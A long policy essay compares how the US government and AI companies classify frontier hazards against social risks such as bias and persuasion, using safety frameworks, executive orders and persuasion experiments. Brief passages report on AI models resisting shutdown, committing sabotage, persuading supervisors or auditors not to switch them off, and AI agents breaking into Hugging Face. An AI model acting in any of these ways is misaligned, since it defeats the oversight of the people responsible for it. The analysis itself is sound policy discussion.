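Treating frontier hazards as a national security matter has put intelligence officials in the leading roles. The NSA's director decides which models count, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force. The administration has identified a cyber threat to civilian infrastructure, but it has also shrunk CISA, the agency that protects that infrastructure. CISA, which deals more openly with hospitals and utilities, has lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, and the White House has proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million.

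Under this frame, the preferred remedy is early access, so that officials can learn what a model can do and selected organisations can repair their systems before attackers get anything similar. This is a sensible use of a few weeks if the flaws can be repaired, but it does little if the model should not be released at all. According to another Jones Walker analysis, the June order resembles oversight but lacks "the ability to say no". The Fable restriction showed that officials can block access, at least for foreign users, but only by means outside the process they had announced.

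The June order does not address social risks. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it does not even mention woke AI, a priority six months earlier. The administration regulates slanted answers through purchasing contracts and dangerous capabilities through security agencies. This is the division Albergotti recommended, except that no equivalent effort deals with biased lending or hiring.

Congress has also played little part. The Brennan Center argues that only Congress can create and fund an independent testing authority. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, told Fortune that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

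### Are the accelerationists still in charge?

Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argue in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that Mythos barely changed the administration's approach and that technology executives can delay White House policy. They expected the order to have little practical effect because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic already had testing agreements with CAISI. The cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 supports their argument. Jones Walker observes that opponents of the review period saw it as a burden on competitiveness rather than a safeguard.

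The administration answers that speed and security go together. In the June order, Trump attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and promises to work with industry so that the country gets the most secure technology quickly. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president defended the Accord in similar terms, preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

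The events of June fit neither account very well. A government run by accelerationists is unlikely to have caused Anthropic to switch off its most advanced models for two and a half weeks. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, complains of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", which is nearly the opposite of CSIS's complaint. Both could be responding to the same lack of settled rules. Frazier and Rozenshtein similarly think the cancelled signing shows that, without a reliable process, policy depends on whoever spoke to the president last, and a panicked, indiscriminate rule becomes more likely after a serious attack.

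### Who gets to see the results

Alondra Nelson's objection that the public will learn nothing from the tests grew stronger when the administration also withheld the framework. In a post that Nolan quotes, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public cannot work if only the companies have read it. Even Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May draft, accept that a classified test, combined with a say over who the trusted partners are, gives officials a way to favor some companies over others.

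The order partly addresses this concern. Officials can share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and confidentiality rules protect the companies' trade secrets. The government also has a good reason to classify the tests, because a published account of how a model broke into a power company would help attackers. That reason does not justify classifying the definition of a covered model or the criteria for choosing partners.

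Officials can also publish a conclusion without its technical basis. After the December meeting, the White House repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A similar statement about each model the government reviewed would give the public the high-level result that Nelson asked for, with little risk to security.

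### Security or primacy

Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) makes the more basic objection that if officials define American technological leadership as a matter of national security, they can treat any proposal to slow AI down as a danger to the country. The national security framing then becomes a reason not to act on frontier hazards, even though it seems to take them seriously.

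The administration is open about this priority. In the June order, it promises to strengthen "our global AI dominance", and Trump cancelled the May signing to protect the lead over China. The administration argues that a country that falls behind will face dangerous models it did not build and cannot control. In a related argument, Chris McGuire, who served on Biden's National Security Council, told GZERO Media that the United States can safely hold back a model like Mythos only while China is several months from having its own, so the lead provides the time for repairs. People who want more caution can also use this argument.

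This argument is a reason to keep a lead over China, but also to use some of that lead for reviewing models. In April, GZERO Media cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese language models were about seven months behind. A 90-day review would have fitted within that margin. The delays would not necessarily have added up from one model to the next, since a developer can train the next model while officials examine the last. The review would slow developers more if it kept their engineers from using their best model in their own research, as the August framework reportedly might. Trump chose 30 days without publishing any estimate of how far the other 60 would have set the United States back in its race with China.

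## How AI companies sort the same risks

Five of the six companies that signed the September Accord had already published safety frameworks. For each hazard it covers, a framework sets a level of capability at which the company will add safeguards or hold a model back. Bias and misinformation mostly come under other documents, mainly the usage policy, which places duties on the customer rather than the developer.

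### What the frameworks cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the second if it can replace the few hundred experts who could design new weapons of these kinds. The third covers models with enough access and independence inside an institution, such as an AI company, to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth covers models that can automate the work of top research teams, an ability Anthropic for now tests only in AI research. The company limits the policy to catastrophic risks and leaves "other concerns" to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. This version dates from July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

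None of the four thresholds covers cyberattacks, although three months earlier Anthropic had held Mythos back from general release because of what it could do to other people's software. A company can evidently take a risk seriously without listing it. Leaving bias off these lists therefore doesn't prove neglect, but it does mean the framework sets no level of bias at which the company would have to act.

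OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI reserves them for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, covers similar risks and adds manipulation. The frameworks that Meta and xAI published in 2025 are shorter.

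| Company and version | Hazards tracked | Persuasion | Bias and misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by models; automated research | No separate threshold | Usage policy and research on societal impacts |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | Removed in 2025; now under usage rules and misuse investigations | Product research on bias; misuse investigations |
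| Google, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; automated AI research and misaligned models | Tracked as "harmful manipulation" | Google's wider responsibility practices |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons | No separate category | Use policy for its Llama models |
| xAI, August 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; loss of control | No separate category | No separate category |

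The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, treats three risk domains as agreed: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compares this list with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which adds harmful manipulation. Persuasion is thus the borderline case, and two of the largest companies changed how they classify it, in opposite directions, within six months.

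### Two decisions about persuasion

OpenAI's risk framework used to track persuasion alongside weapons, cyberattack and what the company called model autonomy. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, saying that many of the problems it poses need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", which a company can't supply by adjusting one model. OpenAI also said that the framework now covered only severe harm, as OpenAI defines it, and that persuasion did not meet the criteria.

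OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion elsewhere. Its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. Its usage rules forbid political campaigning and lobbying, and its staff investigate influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion. The company had also supported bills in Florida and California on labelling the origin of AI-generated content.

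Under the criteria, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is:

- plausible, so that someone can trace a path from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable, with tests that follow the potential for that harm closely;
- severe, by the definition of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars;
- net new, meaning that people could not do the same thing at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021;
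- instantaneous or irremediable, so that the harm is immediate or nobody can undo it.

The company did not say which of these criteria persuasion fails. Persuasion seems most likely to fail the last, because a model that persuades voters over several months does its damage gradually, and opponents can respond in the meantime. It may also fail the third, because many people would have to act on what they had been told before thousands died.

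Biased hiring fails the criteria more clearly, because employers discriminated long before 2021 and a court can order compensation. The criteria therefore exclude most social risks without OpenAI having to call them unimportant. They also exclude harm that builds up gradually. If a widely used model slightly underrated women, women could lose enormous sums over ten years, and the harm would still not qualify because no single part of the loss would be sudden or impossible to remedy.

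OpenAI was more flexible about self-improvement. A model that speeds up AI research injures nobody directly, but OpenAI tracks this capability because faster progress could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". One could argue for tracking persuasion on the same grounds, since it could make other hazards worse. A persuasive model might get an engineer to reveal a password or convince its supervisors not to switch it off. OpenAI accepts part of this argument. It mentions social engineering (tricking people into granting access) under one of five "research categories" that it studies but has not given their own thresholds.

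OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to those research categories in the same revision, explaining that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. Moving a hazard to a research category therefore did not mean that the company considered it trivial or political. But OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether, so a persuasion score can no longer delay a release.

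On 22 September 2025, by contrast, Google added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Google uses the term for the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company acts. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. Flynn, King and Dragan attributed the addition to scientific progress, as Google could now apply its research on how generative AI manipulates people. The same revision also addressed models that might resist being shut down, which Axios emphasised in its headline, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

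Google's category is narrower than persuasion in general, because it covers only manipulation expected to cause severe harm. Below that level of harm, it would not cover a chatbot that leans left on tax policy or even a fairly successful disinformation campaign. Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold "exploratory" when it published an experiment on manipulation in March. In April Google added a lower set of levels to catch less extreme risks earlier, but only for weapons and for automated AI research and misalignment, so manipulation below the severe level still triggers no response under the framework.

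By September 2025 the European code already listed harmful manipulation. Flynn and colleagues do not mention the code, so its influence on Google is a guess. The code did influence OpenAI, which published a second framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets the code and California's frontier law (OpenAI 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation among its four risks, with election interference as an example, and sets a much lower bar for harm in general, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident.

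OpenAI had put persuasion back in its documents thirteen months after removing it, though the company's opinion had hardly changed. The second framework has three tiers of capability, each with examples, for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

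That argument makes some sense, because a recipe for a pathogen is dangerous once a single stranger has it, whereas an influence campaign needs many messages over weeks, during which the company may notice it. The argument is weaker for models with downloadable weights, since nobody can monitor copies on other people's computers. It also depends on the company continuing to pay for the monitoring and acting on what it finds.

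### Testing for political slant

Companies also test their models for political bias, again outside their safety frameworks. Anthropic published the method and results of one such test in November 2025, a month before memo M-26-04 suggested the same technique to federal agencies. The test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, in nine formats that included essays, stories and jokes. A pair might ask for the case for the Democratic approach to health care and then for the Republican one. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded whether the tested model answered both prompts equally thoroughly and willingly, whether it acknowledged opposing arguments, and whether it refused.

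Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs and xAI's Grok 4 in 96%. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Models acknowledged the other side much less often, with Opus 4.1 doing so in 46% of answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%.

Anthropic wrote the questions and supplied the grader, which is a reason for caution, but it also ranked two competitors above itself and released the material so others could repeat the test. All of these models are now out of date. The high scores are compatible with the leftward lean that the Washington Post found in newer models in 2026, because the Post looked at the positions models took when asked about an issue. A model could write excellent speeches for both parties and still favour one when a user wants an answer.

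No threshold in Anthropic's safety framework depends on the score. A bad result would embarrass the company and might now lose it a federal contract, but it would not be a reason to hold back a model the way help with a biological weapon would be.

### Sacks's two charges

How a company sorted risks did little to protect it from political attack. In October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published a talk that described AI as "a real and mysterious creature" and urged companies to be open about what they were building. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, responded by accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture through fearmongering. He also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

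Sacks made the second charge days later, after Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and large Democratic donor, praised Anthropic as one of "the good guys". Sacks wrote that the real issue was the company's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states such as California.

That is hard to reconcile with SB 53, the California bill on catastrophic hazards that Anthropic had backed. The bill requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and doesn't regulate the political slant of a model's answers. People who wanted a narrow definition of safety had hoped that leaving bias out would keep people from linking safety to political bias. Sacks linked them anyway, and he seems to have been reacting more to Anthropic's supporters and the bill's origin than to its text.

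Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered in a statement that month without naming Sacks. He said that the company had publicly praised Trump's AI Action Plan and that he had discussed American leadership in AI with the president at an energy summit. On regulatory capture, he said that Anthropic had supported SB 53 only after legislators exempted all but the biggest developers; the bill's main duties start at $500 million in annual revenue. On bias, he cited several studies that had not found Anthropic's models "uniquely politically biased".

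The exemption answers the complaint about start-ups well, because a company trying to crush small rivals with paperwork would be unlikely to insist on sparing them. It answers the broader charge less well, because a large developer can still gain from a law that requires its large competitors to copy what it already does. The reply on bias was carefully worded, since "uniquely" leaves open the possibility that every company's models lean the same way.

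404 Media criticized both sides. It thought many critics of the industry would agree with Sacks that warnings like Clark's are self-serving, because they make the companies seem more powerful. But it also argued that Sacks and Elon Musk had found a better way to shape regulation to benefit their own investments, by working for the president. The point about Sacks's interests is fair, but it doesn't show that he was wrong about Anthropic's.

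### The Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits on military use. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic was willing to do most defence work but refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei said that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The federal ban, the supply-chain label and Anthropic's lawsuit followed.

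The Pentagon had a reasonable argument that elected officials and the laws they pass are supposed to decide how the armed forces operate, and that a manufacturer does not normally keep a veto over its product after selling it. Anthropic could reply that it was free to decline a sale, and that "any lawful use" offers little protection where legislators have not yet considered what AI makes possible. Refusing a sale is much easier to defend than demanding control afterward, but Anthropic's punishment went well beyond losing a contract.

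The contested uses are covered by Anthropic's rules on what customers may do, which is also where the companies put misinformation, rather than by the four thresholds in its safety framework. One of the most serious disputes so far between an AI company and the US government was therefore about a limit from the supposedly less important document. The dispute also fits poorly into the division between social risks and frontier hazards, because the feared wrongdoer was the government rather than a careless employer or a terrorist.

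### OpenAI asks for a law

OpenAI pressed Congress for mandatory rules in September 2026, when its own framework was under strain. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework because its Astra model was approaching Critical, the highest cyber threshold, and that new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. A day earlier, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) had covered a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing models against such thresholds. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

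On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had crossed the threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The 2025 framework required the company to halt development of any such model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI now described stronger safeguards for Astra's release. Because this risk was on the framework's list, OpenAI had to assess its safeguards, though it may have judged them generously. It has no equivalent procedure for a model that reaches some level of bias.

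Eight days later, Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, set out a four-part strategy, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). The company would lobby Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, support state laws that strengthen "the broader AI safety ecosystem", work with other laboratories on industry standards, and help build global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". OpenAI also emailed congressional offices, urging them to "act now".

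Besides conviction, OpenAI had political reasons to hurry. A company that expects Congress to legislate would rather help write the bill than leave it to critics. Senator Josh Hawley was preparing an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and called OpenAI's conduct "reckless". Senator Bernie Sanders was reportedly drafting a ban on superintelligence.

OpenAI's more detailed programme, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, keeps to frontier hazards. It has three aims: common rules on transparency and accountability, with stronger public testing bodies; better cyber defence; and "pacing the frontier", or making sure that safety keeps up with capability. It proposes that governments require developers, the companies that host models, the businesses that deploy them and their users to secure the systems they control. Responsibility for preventing another incident like the one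 at Hugging Face would then extend well beyond the company whose agents carried it out.

Amodei's November proposals are similar in scope and in some ways stricter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits that prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a way to control the overall pace of AI development. None of these five principles concerns discrimination or misinformation.

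### Conviction or cost

One explanation is that such rules are cheap for the companies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A law requiring developers to publish a framework costs little for those that already have one. Liability for social harm is harder to budget for because it grows with use, whereas a single safety report can cover the whole model. If a model wrongs one user in a million, a company with a billion users has a thousand possible plaintiffs.

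This explanation has gaps. Under present discrimination law, the usual defendant is the employer or lender who uses a system, so a company that only trains models has less to lose from those rules than the explanation implies. Companies have also not favoured frontier rules in general, since much of the industry fought SB 1047. And OpenAI has supported some rules on social risks, such as the labelling bills in Florida and California, when it was already helping to run a coalition that develops standards for such labels. Up to 2025, what a rule would cost the companies predicts their positions better than the category of harm does.

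The other explanation is that they believe what they say about the danger. Amodei was working on AI risk in 2016, before Anthropic existed and before there were any frontier laws to shape. In the November essay he says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Some of this is visible from outside. Anthropic limited access to Mythos and has begun to work with embedded evaluators. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is much narrower than a pause in training, and the company can end it at any time, but it would still be an odd step if the company's warnings were only marketing.

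According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's framework committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Since February 2026, the framework has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it cannot follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

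If that is right, a company that fears the technology needs a law binding its competitors, as does one that only wants to burden them. Both would ask for regulation, so Sacks's charge is hard to prove or refute from lobbying alone. The kind of regulation a company requests is better evidence, because publishing a framework costs either kind of company almost nothing, while an enforceable speed limit would delay products that bring in billions. This evidence is still imperfect, because a limit could also keep today's leaders ahead, and Amodei accepts that his strategy works better for a company in the lead.

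A ban of the kind Sanders was planning would hurt the leading AI companies most. Amodei opposes one because he considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Speed limits are therefore close to the most damaging rule for its own business that Anthropic has endorsed, and its voluntary steps towards them will show how much it is prepared to lose before a law imposes the same losses on its rivals.

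## Can the two kinds of risk be told apart?

The companies' safety frameworks, CAISI's list of tests and the arguments for a narrow meaning of "AI safety" all separate technical dangers from political or social ones. The reasons for calling a danger technical mostly come down to four criteria:

- People agree that the outcome is bad. Hardly anyone wants a pandemic, but Americans disagree about what fair treatment requires.
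- Someone can measure the danger. Lutnick told CAISI to look at "demonstrable risks".
- The harm is very large. OpenAI reserves its tracked categories for severe harm, such as thousands of deaths.
- A rule against the danger would not restrict speech. The attendee at the NAIAC meeting who wanted a narrow definition gave content moderation as an example of a political concept.

Safety researchers already assume agreement and measurability. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, someone who asks how to prevent an outcome assumes that it is harmful and that an observer with enough information could tell whether it had happened. If the four criteria always classified a risk the same way, they would define technical risk well, but in most real cases they conflict.

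### Four cases

If a bank's model approves fewer applicants from one group than from another, an auditor can measure the gap from the bank's records, and a rule against it governs lending decisions rather than speech. By those two criteria, the risk looks technical.

It is harder to agree on whether an unequal result is unjust. Suppose the bank gets 100 applications from each group, and 80 people in the first group and 60 in the second would repay. A perfectly accurate model approves exactly those people, so the approval rates differ by 20 points although the bank has refused nobody who would have repaid. If the bank equalises the rates at 70%, it has to refuse ten people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to ten in the second who will default. Whether the unequal result is unjust depends on why fewer people in the second group would repay, and on whether the law should look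 at a practice's effects or only at its motives. The Biden and Trump budget offices worded their memos differently on the second question.

The scale of the harm depends on whether one looks at each household separately or adds them together. *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns*, a 2024 report from the Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), discusses lending. An error-prone loan officer handles a few applications a week, but a flawed model can misjudge hundreds, and several banks may use the same model. The total harm could be very large, but it would accumulate one household at a time.

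The answers are almost the opposite for a request for help with a biological weapon. Everyone agrees that the outcome would be terrible, and it could kill a great many people. Testers can measure only part of the risk. They can find out how much a model helps a novice with the steps towards a weapon, but they cannot carry out the attack to learn how often it would succeed. The model's answer is text that a user asked for, so a law that makes the model withhold it restricts information, even if the reason is good.

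There is little agreement about the dangers of mass persuasion, because people tend to call it manipulation when the other side does it and argument when their own side does. A rule against it would also cover political speech, which American law protects more strongly than almost any other kind.

There is nearly complete agreement about the last case, a chatbot that encourages a teenager's self-harm. In October 2026, eight states, seven of them with Republican attorneys general, sued OpenAI over harm to teenagers and others, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Testers can pose as distressed teenagers and count the dangerous replies, but proving that a reply caused an injury is much harder. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, found that by 25 October no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

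Judges have not settled whether such a reply is speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes a companion chatbot, over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She also accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled, and the case ended in October 2026 without resolving whether the output was speech.

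Conway offered a way around the problem by treating the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. Legislators could apply the same distinction to weapons risks by regulating how a developer tests and secures a model rather than what the model may say.

| Case | Do people agree it is bad? | Can someone measure it? | How large is the harm? | Would a rule restrict speech? |
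|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased loan model | Yes for deliberate discrimination; disputed for unequal effects | Yes, from lending records | Small per person, large in total | No |
| Bioweapon query | Yes | Partly: the help, but not the attack | Possibly catastrophic | Yes, by withholding information |
| Mass persuasion | Often no | Effects in experiments, yes; reach is harder | Small per person, but could decide a close election | Yes |
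| Chatbot encouraging a teenager's self-harm | Yes | The replies, yes; the cause of an injury, rarely | One person at a time, among many users | Unsettled; design rules may avoid it |

The loan model and the bioweapon query are the standard examples of a social risk and a frontier hazard. The loan model clearly meets the criteria of measurability and speech, while the bioweapon query clearly meets those of agreement and scale. It is therefore wrong to call bias political on the grounds that nobody can measure it, or to call bioweapon rules technical on the grounds that they leave speech alone. People seem to sort these two cases mostly by agreement and scale. The teenager's case is hard to sort that way because it meets the agreement criterion but not the scale criterion.

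### One method for two kinds of refusal

The two groups of risk also overlap in their technical causes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because both appear in the text the models were trained on.

Developers can use the same methods to make a model refuse a racist joke and to make it refuse a recipe for nerve gas, changing only the examples and the written policy. Before training begins, they can remove hateful passages or dangerous chemistry from the training text. After training, they can show the model sample conversations in which an assistant declines a request. They can then have people, or another model, compare pairs of answers, and adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Once the product is on sale, separate filters can screen what users type and what the model replies. Testers check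 the result by sending forbidden requests and counting how many get through.

Both kinds of refusal can also go too far, as Gemini's did. Critics of content moderation have a fair point about the shared method, since a company that can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens can also train it to refuse questions about immigration. No technical barrier stops a company from turning the first kind of safeguard into the second, so the limits have to come from law, competition or the company's own rules.

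Still, the developer's aim often differs between the two kinds of risk. Anyone can write a racist joke, so the company mainly wants its model to refuse to write one. With nerve gas, it would prefer a model that lacks the knowledge, because a thief or a clever user may get past the refusal. Removing text before training is therefore better suited to nerve gas than to slurs, since a moderator might need the model to recognise a slur, and a model that had never seen one would do so poorly. Guarding the weights also matters far more for weapons than for jokes. The shared method has little relevance to lending, where the harm comes from the loans a bank's model denies and the bank has to change the data or the decision rule.

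### What the persuasion experiments found

Two research groups have measured persuasion by AI with unusual care, and their results appear to contradict each other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The UK AI Security Institute, which employs several of the researchers, funded the work.

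In the first experiment, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, then rated it again after a text chat with a person or an AI model trying to change their minds. These chats lasted a median of 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI model about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than the non-political chat did, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

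The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The debaters still lost by 4.1 points. They matched the AI only when the researchers slowed the models to human speed, at about 50 words and a minute and a half per message. That cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and across the experiments the number of claims closely tracked how much people changed their views. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

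In a final test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI model raised it by about 21.

Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI models' effect on political attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on attitudes was no longer detectable, and neither the models nor the humans still had a detectable effect on donations.

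In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied AI persuasion when nobody pays people to sit through an argument. They built a chatbot and gave it to registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight more weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had a normal chatbot, but one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

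Eight weeks of hidden argument shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread), compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. If the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, an estimate the researchers could not distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

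Five weeks into the hidden campaign, only a third of the group had seen the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had picked a topic that fits conversations about work and money. They added an economics story to the news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the message. The rarity of the messages only partly explains the campaign's weak effect, because people whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received over twice as many persuasive messages, yet their views shifted no further. A few passing sentences evidently persuade much less than a long argument. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

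### Where persuasion belongs

The experiments show that persuasion can be measured, arguably better than the danger of a biological attack can. If being measurable made a risk technical, there would be a strong case for calling persuasion a technical risk. But no experiment can show that a given change of mind was harmful. The AI model that raised three times as much for Save the Children used much the same ability that people fear in an election.

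The results also show why testing the model alone cannot determine the scale of the harm, which depends on how much a conversation persuades people and how many people have one. Velez and colleagues therefore want future evaluations to measure how often persuasive content reaches users in ordinary use. This favours monitoring after release, which is roughly how OpenAI chose to handle persuasion when it removed the category from its safety framework. The researchers also point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot says, so outside auditors could detect it by repeating the same prompts and looking for changes in the responses.

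In their study, the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and kept them restrained, but a determined company could train a model to persuade. A political campaign could also text voters instead of waiting for them to raise a subject with a chatbot. So far, though, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has found little evidence of AI-generated content being used to manipulate people at scale, according to Inside Privacy.

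Persuading a few important people is a different risk from persuading the public. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a model with harmful goals that influences the people who are supposed to audit it, a case that belongs with loss of control. Such a model would not need to reach millions of voters, and its auditors would already be reading its answers as part of their job. Evidence that hidden mass campaigns mostly fail therefore does little to rule out this risk, and evidence that one conversation can change people's views substantially is directly relevant to it.

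It therefore makes sense to split persuasion between the two groups instead of moving the whole subject back and forth. The European code of practice places all of it with the frontier hazards, but the code also separates the two groups less strictly. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it requires developers to look for other systemic risks as well, including risks to fundamental rights.

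### Sorting by remedy instead

The 2024 report from the Center for Data Innovation sorts 28 common worries about AI by what, if anything, government should do about each, and does not use "political" as a category. The five options are to regulate AI specifically, regulate more generally, help in some other way specific to AI, help in some other general way, or do nothing new.

The report's recommendations don't follow the usual division between social risks and frontier hazards. It recommends AI-specific help without regulation for discrimination, voter manipulation, cyberattack, newly designed pathogens and superintelligence. For discrimination, this means better disclosure about models; for voter manipulation, voter education; and for new pathogens, government work on tests for dangerous biological capabilities. Where AI makes known bioweapons easier to build, the report recommends general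 regulation that makes laboratories check their customers, because it expects an attacker to need a laboratory and materials as well as a chatbot. It recommends AI-specific rules for only four risks, none of them from its section on catastrophic scenarios: government surveillance, harmful automated decisions, fraud and general safety risks.

Sorting risks by where an intervention would work is practical because a legislator can do it without first deciding whether discrimination is political. It also separates parts of a problem that go by the same name. The report treats flawed automated decisions as a different concern from discrimination. It describes a ban on some government uses of AI as worth considering, because a public agency, unlike a bank that makes bad loans, may lose nothing by making a bad decision about a citizen.

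But the answers depend on the evidence available in 2024 and on ITIF's general wariness of regulation. The report recommended no policy on unhealthy attachments to chatbots because there was too little research on who used them and why. It said that cyberattacks still needed much human labour and that the risks of superintelligence were hypothetical and unprovable. Two years later, states were suing over chatbots and teenagers, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. Anyone repeating the exercise now would have to move several worries to other categories, without any change in values. Others would stay in the same category for legal reasons. The report argues that the First Amendment limits what officials can do about political bias in chatbots and the manipulation of voters, and better evidence would not remove that limit.

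### What a definition is for

Harding and Kirk-Giannini approach the boundary by asking which definition of AI safety would be most useful. They want a definition that explains why typical safety projects belong to one field and that helps reduce harm. They compare their own broad definition with two narrower ones.

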